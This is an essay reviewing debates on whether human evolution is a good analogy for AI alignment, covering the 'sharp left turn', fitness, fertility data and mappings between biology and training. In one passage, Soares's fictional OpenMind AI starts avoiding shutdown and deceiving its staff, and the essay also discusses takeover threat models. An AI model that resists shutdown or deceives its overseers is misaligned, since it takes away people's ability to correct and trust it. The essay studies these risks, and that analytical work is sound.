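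A third reader proposed a way that Soares's claim could come true in ordinary training. Early on, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goals. Gradient descent then favours a system that pursues goals more coherently, because it scores better. The original goals are spread across the many rules, so nothing in the gradient makes the new system inherit them. This account shows more clearly than the comparison with apes what to look for in a network, but the reader offered it as an intuition and admitted to not understanding the problem well.

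One commenter argued that if an AI's abilities grow gradually, developers can keep supplying corrective training as each new failure appears. But the commenter also noted that people may be unable to judge the outputs of a system beyond a certain level, and that a careless rival can always increase its own system's abilities faster.

### OpenMind, and what would change Soares's mind

Soares illustrates the whole sequence with OpenMind, a fictional company. It trains AI systems in video games and simulations, and finds that they readily pursue objectives its staff describe in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, so that they will accept being shut down. It trains them not to strip-mine in Minecraft, so that they will have little impact on their surroundings. It also trains them on moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent, and they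 learn the right answers as easily as they learn anything else. The staff conclude that alignment was easy.

Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that lesson carries over perfectly, since the error makes a system plan worse. The training to accept shutdown stops working, and the AI begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff when that is useful. OpenMind had used similar methods for both lessons, but the attractor supported only the first.

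The story explains why Soares puts little weight on the fact that language models do as well on moral dilemmas as on other questions. Chimpanzees follow and learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no particular reason to think that, if both were made more intelligent, chimpanzees would be more likely to remove their hunger drives and eat purely for the sake of fitness. He expects AI systems to keep improving on such measures before the turn, and expects the improvement to create false confidence.

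Soares raises the objection that this makes his view unfalsifiable. He replies that he is naming in advance some results he would not count against it, and that other things could persuade him. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he doesn't specify the thresholds and hopes to recognize them when they come. A full superintelligence that arrived without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to matter. He concedes that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. Without stated thresholds, an outsider cannot tell which results should lower his confidence, and this is a real weakness of the scenario as he wrote it.

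### The analogy against other research plans

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published on 12 July, Soares (2022) used the example of human evolution to criticize several lines of research. He wrote imaginary conversations with other researchers and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their plans.

To the proposal that developers should train AI to be truthful, Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at anything through the "sharp left turn", even at something as simple as making diamonds. By default, he argued, the system would stop pursuing that aim, much as humans departed from maximizing their genetic fitness when they invented birth control. Another proposal was to train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers could catch plans to deceive them. In response, Soares asked the reader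 to imagine an observer scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution. The observer finds the hunger instincts, decodes most of the visual cortex, and plans to correct the animals' drives once they are clever enough to understand inclusive genetic fitness. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scanning tools can no longer interpret its thoughts.

Soares also considers the reply that every training step teaches the system a little about how to succeed and a little about what to aim for, so a perfect training objective would eventually produce both skill and the right goal. He answers that much of the skill will come from somewhere other than training, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks instead of genes. The analogy matters most to his case here, because if abilities can grow outside the process that shapes goals, a developer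 can't correct the goals as fast as the abilities grow.

Soares imagines an opponent who objects that natural selection never tried to align humans with IGF, and that a little cleverness from developers who do try might be enough. He accepts that clever ideas might work, but says that those he has considered would fail, and asks for specific ones. In his earlier post he had granted that people who can foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection had. The opponent accepts the facts about humans but disputes what they imply for a process with a designer, and Soares bases his answer on the attractor argument.

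### DeepMind's separate claims

On 12 August, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, broke the scenario into three main claims and two optional ones in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022; Vika is Victoria Krakovna's forum name). They tied most of them to items in Yudkowsky's list. The last column below adds what the human case can contribute to each claim.

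| Claim | Argument from Yudkowsky's list | Bearing of human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Abilities generalize to many domains without special training | General intelligence has a simple core (item 22) | Strong: people do rocketry and topology without selection for either |
| 1a, optional. Abilities in different domains generalize at the same time | Gains from intelligence are highly correlated (item 15) | Mixed: farming came thousands of years before rocketry |
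| 1b, optional. They do so in a sudden jump | None listed | Fast compared with genetic change, but slow by the calendar |
| 2. Alignment techniques that used to work fail in the transition | Alignment has no simple core (item 22), and accepting correction conflicts with pursuing goals (item 23) | The drives that once served IGF stopped doing so as reliably |
| 3. People cannot step in, because they notice too late or cannot solve the problem in time | People cannot coordinate to hold off AGI (item 4) | None: selection had no overseer who might have noticed |

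Someone can therefore fully accept the human case and still reject the third claim, on which the catastrophe depends. Separating the claims also makes them easier to study.

For the first claim, Vika and colleagues proposed that an AI's abilities could improve faster than training alone would allow if the AI also learned outside training, as human culture changes outside the genes and faster than they do. An AI might write documents for its own later use, or search for better prompts. Training might find a general learning procedure that replaces many specialized tricks. An input that explains how to reason step by step might let the AI do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's.

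A sudden jump could come from gaining a single missing skill. If an AI has been improving steadily in many areas but one weakness holds them all back, fixing it would improve performance in all of them at once. One candidate is situational awareness, an AI's understanding that it is a system in training or in use, which it could take into account in its plans.

In a follow-up, the DeepMind researchers examined the plan they found most promising, which was to obtain a model with good goals before the turn and rely on it to protect those goals. They found some encouragement in human history, since human values seem to have survived the arrival of language and writing. But they considered this weak evidence, because selection may have kept favouring values such as relationships and social status. A commenter raised the more serious objection that an AI could keep its goals, as humans kept their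 old drives, and still stop doing what its makers want, because those goals had matched the makers' wishes only in its old environment.

### From illustration to evidence

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution only as an illustration and did not expect it to bear much scrutiny. By 2022, Yudkowsky was calling human evolution the one data point and the only known case, and Soares was calling it the one real example. Soares wrote that humans "predictably" kept their old motives. The human case was first used to show that an optimizer can produce another optimizer with a different objective. By 2022 it was also used as evidence for how abruptly abilities rise and how late the mismatch appears.

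Yudkowsky and Soares did not rely only on the evolution analogy, since they also made arguments about beliefs, goals and shutdown. Still, some people who shared their worries disliked the new emphasis on it. A commenter under Soares's post quoted Ronny Fernandez, who had written on Twitter that he did not like analogies with human evolution "except as illustrations" and did not think they were what had convinced the people who used them. He thought the real argument was that ideal agency has a short description and human values do not, so a search for capable systems will find many agents but few that people would be glad to have built. Another commenter asked Soares whether raising a child should also count as a real example of developing intelligence, and pointed out that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between building an AI and evolution, so people cannot use the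 human example alone to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

The scenario nevertheless became a topic in its own right. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page defines it, without mentioning evolution, as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains but the alignment properties of earlier stages do not. The page lists twelve posts, including one by Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda that argues people may be able to see such turns coming. AI Safety Fundamentals, a set of introductory courses, included a recording of Yudkowsky's list among its resources, so newcomers could encounter human evolution there as the one precedent for what training an AGI would do.

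## Have humans stopped serving their genes?

Yudkowsky and Soares based their forecasts partly on the claim that people do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), the one thing natural selection favoured. Some critics of this premise argue that humans have served their genes better than almost any other large animal. Others argue that selection never had one fixed target that humans could have abandoned.

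### What people would refuse

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022) is Soares's reply to people who kept disputing his claim that humans do not maximize IGF. It separates claims that he thought his opponents were conflating. The modest claim is that humans do not literally optimize for IGF and regularly trade it off against other things. The more controversial claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include IGF, the future would not be particularly good.

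Soares supports the modest claim with thought experiments. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that uses calculation to do what the enjoyment did for your ancestors, such as leading them to settle in safe places with plenty of food, and does it better. You might refuse because potential partners would find you dull, so Soares adds that the procedure also makes you more attractive, by exactly enough to cancel the loss. An agent that cared only about IGF would accept this offer, but Soares would refuse it, and he expects his readers would too.

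In a sharper version, someone offers to kill you and replace you with an entity made of the same atoms, which will do as much as those atoms can to increase the IGF of your particular genes. By the standard of IGF, this is close to the best offer anyone could make, yet most people would find it abhorrent. Soares says he would gladly die and be replaced by something that used his atoms to bring about what he would want on full reflection, partly because he would expect it to reconstruct him. He therefore objects to the goal of maximizing IGF rather than to being replaced.

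One reader objected that such questions cannot reveal what a mind is optimizing for, because agreeing to these procedures would usually harm a person's chances of having children in the present culture, so a real fitness maximizer would also say no. Another reader answered that people can still ask themselves the question in private, with nobody to impress. But introspection is not very reliable evidence about what a brain does, and behaviour is a better test.

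### Why don't men compete to donate sperm?

Sperm donation is the standard example of behaviour that a fitness maximizer would change. According to *ethical sperm donation*, a page on gwern.net, the average donor at Cryos, the largest Danish sperm bank, can assume he has fathered 25 children. One donor in an American registry had 70 and appears to have passed 200 by 2013. Men in a stable population average a little over two children, so the Cryos donor has more than ten times as many, and other people raise them. If men cared mainly about IGF, they would compete for places and pay to donate, but in fact sperm banks pay them.

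A commenter who looked into sperm donation found it a less clear-cut example than it seems. Sperm banks accept between 1% and 10% of applicants, and customers pass over a substantial fraction of the men accepted. Donors also have to donate regularly and abstain from orgasm in between, which makes it harder to find a partner. However, these obstacles do not explain why so few men apply. If a bank accepts 5% of applicants and its donors match the Danish average of 25 children each, an applicant can expect 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 children, which is more than half the number in an ordinary family.

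In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell cited exceptions, such as men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay and the few who have committed felonies to father more children. His opponent agreed that these men probably count as trying to maximize something like inclusive genetic fitness, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but said there are very few such people.

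*Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* claimed a broader set of exceptions, citing people its author knew who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind, for instance by waiting for a fitter partner or improving their finances first. Critics replied that such parents don't donate eggs or persuade their brothers to donate sperm. They added that poorer parents tend to have more children, so someone who wanted IGF for its own sake would at least seriously consider raising many children in poverty. Most parents who want large families would reject that because they also want their children to be happy. The author eventually marked the essay as deprecated, having used "optimizer" in a wider sense than Soares had.

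### The case that humans are a success

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) accepts most of this and calls it irrelevant. In his view, evolution should be judged by something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. If a typical great ape species scores 1 on this measure, he puts humans above 10,000. He says that Soares criticizes a detail of evolution's design while ignoring how well the design worked. A brain that consciously calculated IGF would probably have been a bad design, and evolution instead built many overlapping drives, any of which can fail in many individuals without harming the species.

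Cannell also argues that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, there should be traces of earlier species that became intelligent and then died out, such as the ruins of elephant cities. He knows of none. He admits that this evidence is biased, since anyone who asks the question belongs to a species that survived. The absence of ruins is also weak evidence because, as came up in the comments, human-level intelligence may be rare, in which case there would be no ruins whether or not it was dangerous to a species.

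Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She begins with the usual charge that people who cared about spreading their genes would use their present wealth to raise families of fifty children. She replies that natural selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas that stay in people's minds, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. She thinks humans have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and perhaps of spreading to other galaxies, and finds it surprising that urges that worked in 200,000 BC should lead there. She concludes that humanity is plausibly doing "staggeringly well" by selection's standard, though with a large risk of destroying itself first.

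This is less surprising if, as a commenter under Grace's essay argued, creatures with almost any long-term aims would want to survive and gain resources because both would help them achieve those aims. Cannell's opponent made the same point about population size. People develop technology for their own reasons, and the power it gives them leads, for a while, to more copies of human DNA. If this is right, a large population is evidence that humans are capable, but little evidence that they want what selection favoured. An AI might likewise survive and spread after drifting from its makers' purposes.

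### Population and births

The UN's *World Population Prospects* (2024) estimated the world population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projected that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN had projected ten years earlier. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN now gives an 80% chance of a peak within this century, up from 30% a decade ago. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) uses the same projections to put the population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, still growing by 0.83% a year, or roughly 69 million people.

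Birth rates, however, have fallen. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026), women had 4.9 children on average in the 1950s and about 2.3 in 2023. The replacement rate, which keeps a population stable without migration, is usually given as 2.1. Four countries were below it in 1950, and by the 2026 estimates 136 countries and territories are. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026), which uses a slightly earlier UN count of 131, reports that these countries hold about 68% of the world's people. South Korea's rate is 0.76, which makes each generation a little over a third the size of the one before. Its government reportedly spent around $270 billion over sixteen years on encouraging births without stopping the decline. China has tried a smaller measure, a 13% tax on condoms from January 2026.

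Global fertility may already be below replacement level. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think the UN has not fully counted recent falls in fertility in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. They also estimate that the global replacement level is nearer 2.20 births per woman than 2.1, because death rates and sex ratios vary between countries.

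| | UN, medium projection | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
|---|---|---|
| Births per woman in 2026 | 2.23 | 2.19 at most |
| Peak population | 10.29 billion | about 9 billion |
| Year of the peak | 2084 | about 2056 |

The gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is well within measurement error, as the economists say. They care more about the direction, which was downward over the long term in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied. The population will keep growing for decades in either case, because the large generations born earlier are now having children and older people are living longer.

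These figures support both sides. Cannell is right that humans have done extraordinarily well by the count of living people, and nothing in the data suggests that extinction is near. But people in most of the world are having too few children to replace themselves, even though they could feed and keep alive far more children than their ancestors could. Cannell says that forecasts of decline can't count as evidence against him because they have not come true yet. That is a fair objection to citing the forecast population peak, but not to citing low fertility, which is already here.

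### Individual, gene or species?

Cannell counts people, but population geneticists usually describe selection by how common a gene is relative to its alternatives. One commenter under his essay showed that the two measures can disagree. If carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but every copy of A slightly lowers reproduction for everybody, A spreads until every member has it, even if the species dies out as a result. Gene B, which has the reverse effects, disappears although it would have made the species more numerous.

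The Price equation, a general formula for change under selection, shows why. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, it reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *w* is an individual's number of offspring, *w̄* is its average, and *z* is 1 for individuals with the gene and 0 for the rest, so that *z̄* is the gene's share of the population. Take a population in which half the members carry a gene and have 4 surviving offspring each, while the others have 3. Then *w̄* is 3.5, the covariance is 0.25, and the gene's share rises by 0.25/3.5, from 1/2 to 4/7. Now cut everyone's reproduction to a tenth, so that carriers have 0.4 offspring and the others 0.3. The covariance and the average both shrink tenfold, and the share still rises to exactly 4/7, although the population has lost nearly two thirds of its members. Gwern, a writer known for long essays on genetics and statistics, objected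 to Grace's essay on this ground, saying that no term in the equation rewards total existence.

Cannell replied that genes, local groups and species all replicate, and selection acts on each. A gene that damages its group can lose in the long run, and organisms have evolved many defences against genes that spread at their carriers' expense. His opponent granted that selection between species exists but said that the vast majority of the selection that shaped human brains was within the species, between people with different genes. This seems the better explanation of where human motives came from, because species are few and slow to replace one another, whereas the members of a species differ and reproduce in every generation.

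Judging by the species also creates a logical problem. If a search process is judged by whatever large result it eventually led to, no process can ever fail. Cannell avoids this by counting only extinction as misalignment, which makes his claim testable but sets a very low bar. A commenter agreed that humans had not completely failed at IGF, but still thought this was poor evidence about AI because the training methods he expected for advanced AI differ too much from evolution.

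### Will selection correct the fall in births?

Several commenters argued that low fertility will not last, because people who want few children leave few descendants. Groups with higher fertility will replace them, and any heritable traits that make people want children should become more common. Cannell includes this argument in his case, describing people who consciously want many descendants as a reserve whose genes would spread if other mechanisms failed too often.

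A simple calculation shows how fast selection for large families could work. Suppose a tenth of people inherit a leaning towards large families and average 3 children per woman, while everyone else averages 1.6. If all children inherit their parents' leaning exactly and none die in childhood, the smaller group grows by half each generation and the larger one shrinks by a fifth. After five generations, or about 130 years, people with the leaning make up 72% of the population. The total population falls to about 80% of its starting size before recovering.

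Real inheritance is much less exact, so the change would be slower, and it might hardly happen at all if the difference between the groups is mainly cultural. The commenters who predicted a recovery cited no genetic measurements. One sceptical commenter thought that if evolution could easily make people want more children, it would have done so long ago, and that selection today works mostly on cultural differences, which outside influences can quickly wear away. The speed of the decline supports part of this. World fertility fell by half within about seventy years, or under three generations, which is much too fast for genes to have been the cause, so people with much the same genes as their grandparents are making different choices in different circumstances.

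Even a full recovery would mean only that selection was still acting on people alive now, not that they aim at IGF.

### Was there ever a fixed target?

Kaj Sotala objects to the phrase "selected for IGF". His essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) argues that selection favours particular traits, that the favoured traits change over time, and that fitness is only a measure of how strongly selection favours them at a given moment.

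His main biological example is the peppered moth. Most of these moths in England were light until factories blackened some cities. Dark moths were then harder for birds to see and became common, and when the pollution declined, light moths took over again. Some bacteria go through a longer cycle. A strain that makes a toxin together with its antidote kills its competitors and spreads. Once every survivor is immune, the toxin is a waste of energy, so bacteria that have stopped making it do better. Without the toxin, the antidote is also a waste, and once no bacteria have the antidote, the toxin is useful again. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness, as when a few bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbours to death, and leave a population of trees that shade one another and bear less fruit.

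Sotala also gives the example of a breeder who likes light moths. He starts with 100 moths, in which the light version of a gene has a 60% share. He lets the lightest breed and rejects many of the others. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or egg cells, the 120 copies of the light version become 5,400 and the 80 copies of the dark version become 2,600. The fitness of the light version is 5,400/120 = 45, and that of the dark version is 2,600/80 = 32.5. Sotala says it would be odd to describe the breeder as selecting for fitness, since he selected for lightness and the two fitness values measure how strongly he did so.

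On this view, we should expect people to pursue what selection favoured, and Sotala thinks they do. They want to have sex, have children and look after them, among other things, and how they weigh these desires depends on their circumstances. He rejects Yudkowsky's account, in which behaviour served IGF until modern contraception, because foragers have always limited their families, if necessary by infanticide. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Farmers wanted more children because children could work. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 78% of respondents had or wanted children. Cannell adds that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old.

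These facts weaken the case for a late and sudden break, since a preference for fewer children is clearly not new. They don't show that limiting births has always served ends other than IGF, or that it serves IGF now. A mother who must carry her children from camp to camp may have more surviving children if she gives birth to fewer, so limiting births can increase a forager's IGF. This explanation is hard to apply to a well-fed couple in Seoul. The 78% figure also rests on a loose criterion, because it counts a person who has one child and wants no more.

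The first commenter under Sotala's essay accepted nearly all of his biology but not his conclusion. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the best behaviour also changes during training if the opponents change. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, might learn a tactic that beats weak opponents and drop it once they can all defend against it. The tactic stops being rewarded, but the goal is still to win. The commenter argued that the colour of moths likewise does not change at random, because whichever colour helps them survive and breed becomes more common. A breeder chooses a colour first and arranges for it to have the higher fitness, whereas in nature the surroundings determine which colour has the higher fitness.

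Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a version of AlphaGo that trainers reward for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. He added that AlphaGo's rewards consistently push it towards one kind of result on the board, whereas evolution did not give people the single goal of having surviving offspring and leave them to work out the strategy.

The commenter seems right that the rule stays the same. Making the toxin and not making it are opposite traits, but selection favours whichever leaves more descendants. Sotala is right that selection rewarded many separate traits under changing conditions, and that human minds contain those traits and not the rule. His objection therefore corrects the wording of the premise but doesn't remove the pattern Soares cares about, in which a process applies one criterion for a very long time and produces minds that pursue other things. Sotala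 thinks that training an AI directly for one constant goal would avoid this, but the human evidence can't settle a claim about training.

### Traits or molecules

In 2026, a critic of the analogy also objected to writers describing the "goal" of genes as making as many copies as possible of a particular molecule. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA, or it can mean a unit of inheritance that makes offspring resemble their parents, which is what Gregor Mendel studied before anyone knew about DNA. Selection works on the inherited unit. If it favored larger quantities of DNA, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their genome, which would take few resources. They do not, and human red blood cells even discard their nucleus and the DNA in it. The critic adds that most people want a future with many people who resemble them, so by a reasonable measure humans are somewhat aligned with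 passing on their genes.

The point about molecules is sound, and it affects one of Soares's arguments. He asks whether parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children gave up their genomes and moved to computers. Most would not, but if what counts is the spread of inherited traits, such children might still count as descendants. TurnTrout, commenting under Soares's essay, said that the history of selection cannot show which reading is correct, because every ancestor's traits were written in DNA, so the record fits "copy the genome" and "copy the information, in whatever medium" equally well. Soares partly answers this in the essay. He agrees that evolution cannot want anything and has no opinion about which reading is correct, but says this only makes things worse, because an AI might find its makers' wishes just as unclear and care just as little about them.

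The rest of the premise still holds if it is about traits instead of molecules. Someone who wanted to spread their inherited traits would also donate sperm or eggs and have as many children as they could. Wanting the human species to continue is different, because it doesn't favour one's own traits over a neighbour's. Cannell's opponent mentions feeling revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of himself, though that would be complete success in spreading his genes.

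### The premise that remains

The defensible premise of the analogy is about what individuals try to do. Over the whole of human ancestry, selection favoured whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), and it produced people with many aims. Some of these, such as love for one's children, are closely tied to IGF, but hardly anyone aims at IGF itself, and people who understand it regularly pass up easy chances to increase it. Defenders of the analogy should give up some common ways of stating it, because humans have not failed as a species, and contraception did not suddenly break a link between behaviour and IGF that had been intact for 50,000 years. Soares and Cannell's opponent both also accept that evolution had no goal for people to betray.

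Cannell calls this version true but uninteresting, since he judges by the whole population. His argument relies, as he acknowledges, on there being many people whose differences average out. He imagines a single medieval person taking over the world by magic and remaking it as they liked, and puts the chance that the result would still score reasonably well on IGF at between 50% and 90%. He thinks one AI is unlikely to gain that kind of control, but agrees that if it did, the comparison with a whole species would no longer hold and the risk would be high.

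## Which part of biology corresponds to a training run?

Even if the premise about individuals is true, it is relevant to AI only if some part of human history resembles a training run. Natural selection is the usual candidate, but it never adjusted a brain directly.

### Genes, innate rewards and a lifetime of learning

Selection changes how common different genes are. A person's genes direct the growth of a brain that starts out knowing very little. They also direct the growth of its innate reward circuits, which respond to things like sugar or pain by making the person more or less likely to repeat what they just did. The brain then learns throughout the person's life. What it has learned is lost at death, except for what other people have picked up, and the next child starts again from the genes.

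The genome is too small to hold what an adult knows. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes puts the genome at under a gigabyte. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), which would be about 12,500 gigabytes at one bit per synapse. Byrnes later accepted a correction that counting synapses does not measure stored information, since a perfectly regular grid of them would store nothing. He still thinks almost all of a person's knowledge must come from learning, even on very conservative assumptions.

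A person's adult brain is produced by their genome and a lifetime of learning from their surroundings. Natural selection favours genomes that produce brains with high fitness, but it can only change the genome. Gradient descent changes a network's weights, which store what the network has learned, so the weights look more like the adult brain than like the genome.

### Rival ways to match biology with AI

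Byrnes divides the evolution analogy, as a forecast of how people will build AGI, into three parts. First, an outer algorithm automatically searches for an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so engineers can look at the inner algorithm and have no idea how it works. Third, the inner algorithm is the AGI and can run by itself, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes expects AGI to have two of these features but not all three.

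Byrnes's main reason is that people have always written learning algorithms themselves. Automated search is good for finding programs that take little compute to run and are too intricate to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm takes a lot of compute, sometimes occupying a supercomputer for weeks, and works by fairly simple principles. If each candidate needs months to learn enough about the world to be worth testing, a search will test too few candidates to design a good one from scratch. Byrnes therefore compares the genome with the code that engineers write, and within-lifetime learning with the training that the code carries out. Engineers do the work of evolution in this comparison, so evolution has no counterpart in the training run.

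Commenters disputed the claim about automated search. One cited a 2021 project by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which a search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard way for a system to learn from its own successive predictions of reward. Byrnes answered that people had written the rest of the system, probably thousands of lines of code, and that the search only had to pick one formula from fewer than 2¹⁰⁴ candidates, which amounts to at most 104 bits, or 13 bytes, of design. The designers had also made sure that the candidates included known methods.

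GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was a harder case. It can read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it, so gradient descent seems to have produced something that learns without further changes to its weights. Byrnes had considered a stronger version, in which training gives a system both knowledge and an open-ended ability to learn more. He doubted that this would happen, because training does not reward a system for learning what it already knows, but he called this argument probably the weakest link in that part of his case. He wrote that if AGI did arise this way, the evolution analogy would plausibly be fine after all.

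In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman argues that gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, in which a trained model learns from the text it is given while it runs. Pre-training takes far more text than any person ever sees, and teaching a model a new skill by gradient descent takes a large dataset, whereas a person can learn from an explanation or a few examples, as a trained model can from its prompt. Buckman acknowledges that large language models have more parameters than human DNA could account for, and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn baby.

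| In biology | Evolution as training | Genome as code (Byrnes) | Weights as genome (Buckman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers writing code, perhaps with an automated search over a few settings | Training |
| Genome | Usually left out | Training code, including the reward function | Trained weights |
| Within-lifetime learning | Usually left out | Training | In-context learning |
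| Adult human | Trained AI | Trained AI | Trained AI partway through a session |

The choice between these columns determines which facts about humans bear on AI. If evolution corresponds to training, the important fact is that people use condoms, while if a lifetime does, the important facts are about how a child's rewards shape what the adult cares about. The right column may differ between systems. In a discussion under *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner suggested that future systems might do a lot of meta-learning, meaning that training teaches them how to learn, and that evolution might then be a better comparison than human learning.

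Byrnes wrote in 2021 that he had no idea which route to AGI would make safety easier, and that both involved very difficult inner alignment problems, so he did not mean his column as reassurance.

### Ancient and modern humans as separate runs

Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) uses much the same correspondence as Byrnes to argue against the goals claim. In it, the genome corresponds to the training code, the connections in the brain to the weights, and the momentary firing of nerve cells to a network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while handling an input. Training is meant to put useful information into the connections or weights, but selection hardly affects that level because children do not inherit what their parents learned.

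In the usual telling, selection trained humans in the ancestral environment, and the modern world is the deployment in which that training fails. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that nobody alive today did any learning in the ancestral environment. A forager 50,000 years ago and an office worker today began with similar genes but learned from different experiences, so they resemble two networks trained from scratch with the same code on different data.

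In the notation above, AI developers worry that one trained system, *L*(*G*, *E*₁), will behave differently when it moves from *E*₁ to *E*₂. The human evidence is instead a comparison of two systems trained in different environments, *L*(*G*, *E*₁) and *L*(*G*, *E*₂). Pope expects the difference between two such systems to be larger, as a rule, than the change in one system that moves. If so, people who treat our evolutionary past as humanity's training will expect an AI's behaviour to be less stable outside training than it is.

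Ice cream, one of Yudkowsky's standard examples, is a good test of this argument. In Pope's account, circuits in the brain give a high reward for sweet and fatty food. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. On this view, the person learned to like ice cream by eating it, not by misapplying a lesson about honey from the savannah. Pope therefore advises developers not to reward an AI for bad actions. He doesn't claim that this is easy, since developers often use a reward function that is itself the product of training, without knowing exactly what it rewards.

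A closer human parallel to deployment would be an adult forager walking into a modern ice cream shop. Her tastes formed without ice cream, so she might ignore it until somebody persuaded her to try some. She would still be an imperfect match for a network with fixed weights, because her brain would keep learning after she tasted it.

Pope's account changes where the mismatch occurs but doesn't remove it. Selection built the sweetness circuit when sweet things were nearly always nourishing, and the same circuit now responds to sucralose. This still looks like a system shaped in one environment and running in another on Buckman's mapping, where the genome corresponds to trained weights, while on Pope's it looks like a mistake in the reward function. In the 2019 vocabulary, the taste for ice cream is then a failure of outer alignment, where the objective is wrong, rather than of inner alignment.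 Developers know the outer problem well but have not solved it.

The ice cream example also has a factual weakness. Yudkowsky claimed that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. One reader pointed out that a mixture of equal parts honey and animal fat is about 41% sugar and 50% fat, whereas ice cream is typically about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Yudkowsky has also used such a mixture to argue that it is hard to predict a preference from the process that led to it. An alien who had studied human evolution closely might predict that we would want bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not guess that we would prefer something frozen. Pope's distinction between one run and two does not answer this argument.

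### What people learn from reward

Pope thinks the better evidence about AI is how one person's values grow out of their rewards. He and Alex Turner helped develop shard theory, which tries to explain how human values form. On this theory, reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. Over time a person acquires many separate values, or "shards", each of which tends to become active in situations like the ones where it formed.

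If that is how values form, nobody can come to value something they have never thought about. Children learn early what lollipops and other people are, and they easily come to care about them. Yudkowsky had already noted that our ancestors lacked the concept of IGF. Pope infers that they could not have differed in how much they valued it, so selection had no such differences to act on. He compares selection's task to making a plane land at a particular airport by altering only the shape of its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. He concludes that selection's failure to instil IGF is weak evidence about a learner that does have the concept its trainers want it to value.

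The picture is more hopeful because people's values have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up with dogs and loved them probably doesn't want a future without them. Pope doubts that this person would wipe out dogs if given enormous power, though he allows that some people would harm themselves by recklessly altering their own minds. So he expects values to survive a large increase in ability, unlike in Soares's sharp left turn.

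Pope also argues that human learning provides more evidence than evolution does. Billions of people have lived with somewhat different genes, rewards and upbringings, while the human species evolved once. Researchers can watch people learn and run experiments on them, but can only guess at many of the pressures that acted on our ancestors. Pope once gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about how a learner's values relate to its training, and evolution about 4%. He later moved much of the weight to experiments in machine learning.

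The billions of people are less independent as evidence than this suggests, because nearly all of them have similar reward circuits and grew up among other humans. One reader asked Pope to imagine a snake with human-level intelligence that goes to school with human children. Pope agreed that it would probably come to value very different things, because it would not have human-like reward circuits. The human record therefore shows that human rewards and a human upbringing usually lead to recognisably human values. It is much weaker evidence about a learner with some other reward function.

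### From intentions to rewards, and from rewards to values

A critic can accept that a training run is best compared to a lifetime and still see two gaps between what a designer wants and what a system ends up valuing.

Pope acknowledges one gap, between reward and values, and says that humans are misaligned with their own reward circuits. Most people would not press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a member of their family. Byrnes makes the same point about cocaine, which he does not want even though it would be very rewarding. Prediction works similarly. The brain constantly learns to predict what the eyes will see next, but people do not sit in dark rooms to make their predictions more accurate.

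These cases are reassuring to anyone who fears that an AI will care only about its reward signal. But they mean that a developer cannot infer a system's values from the reward it received. So the basic lesson people draw from evolution also holds within a single lifetime. A commenter under *Natural selection vs gradient descent* thinks that evolution illustrates this lesson well, but that other examples or arguments would work too.

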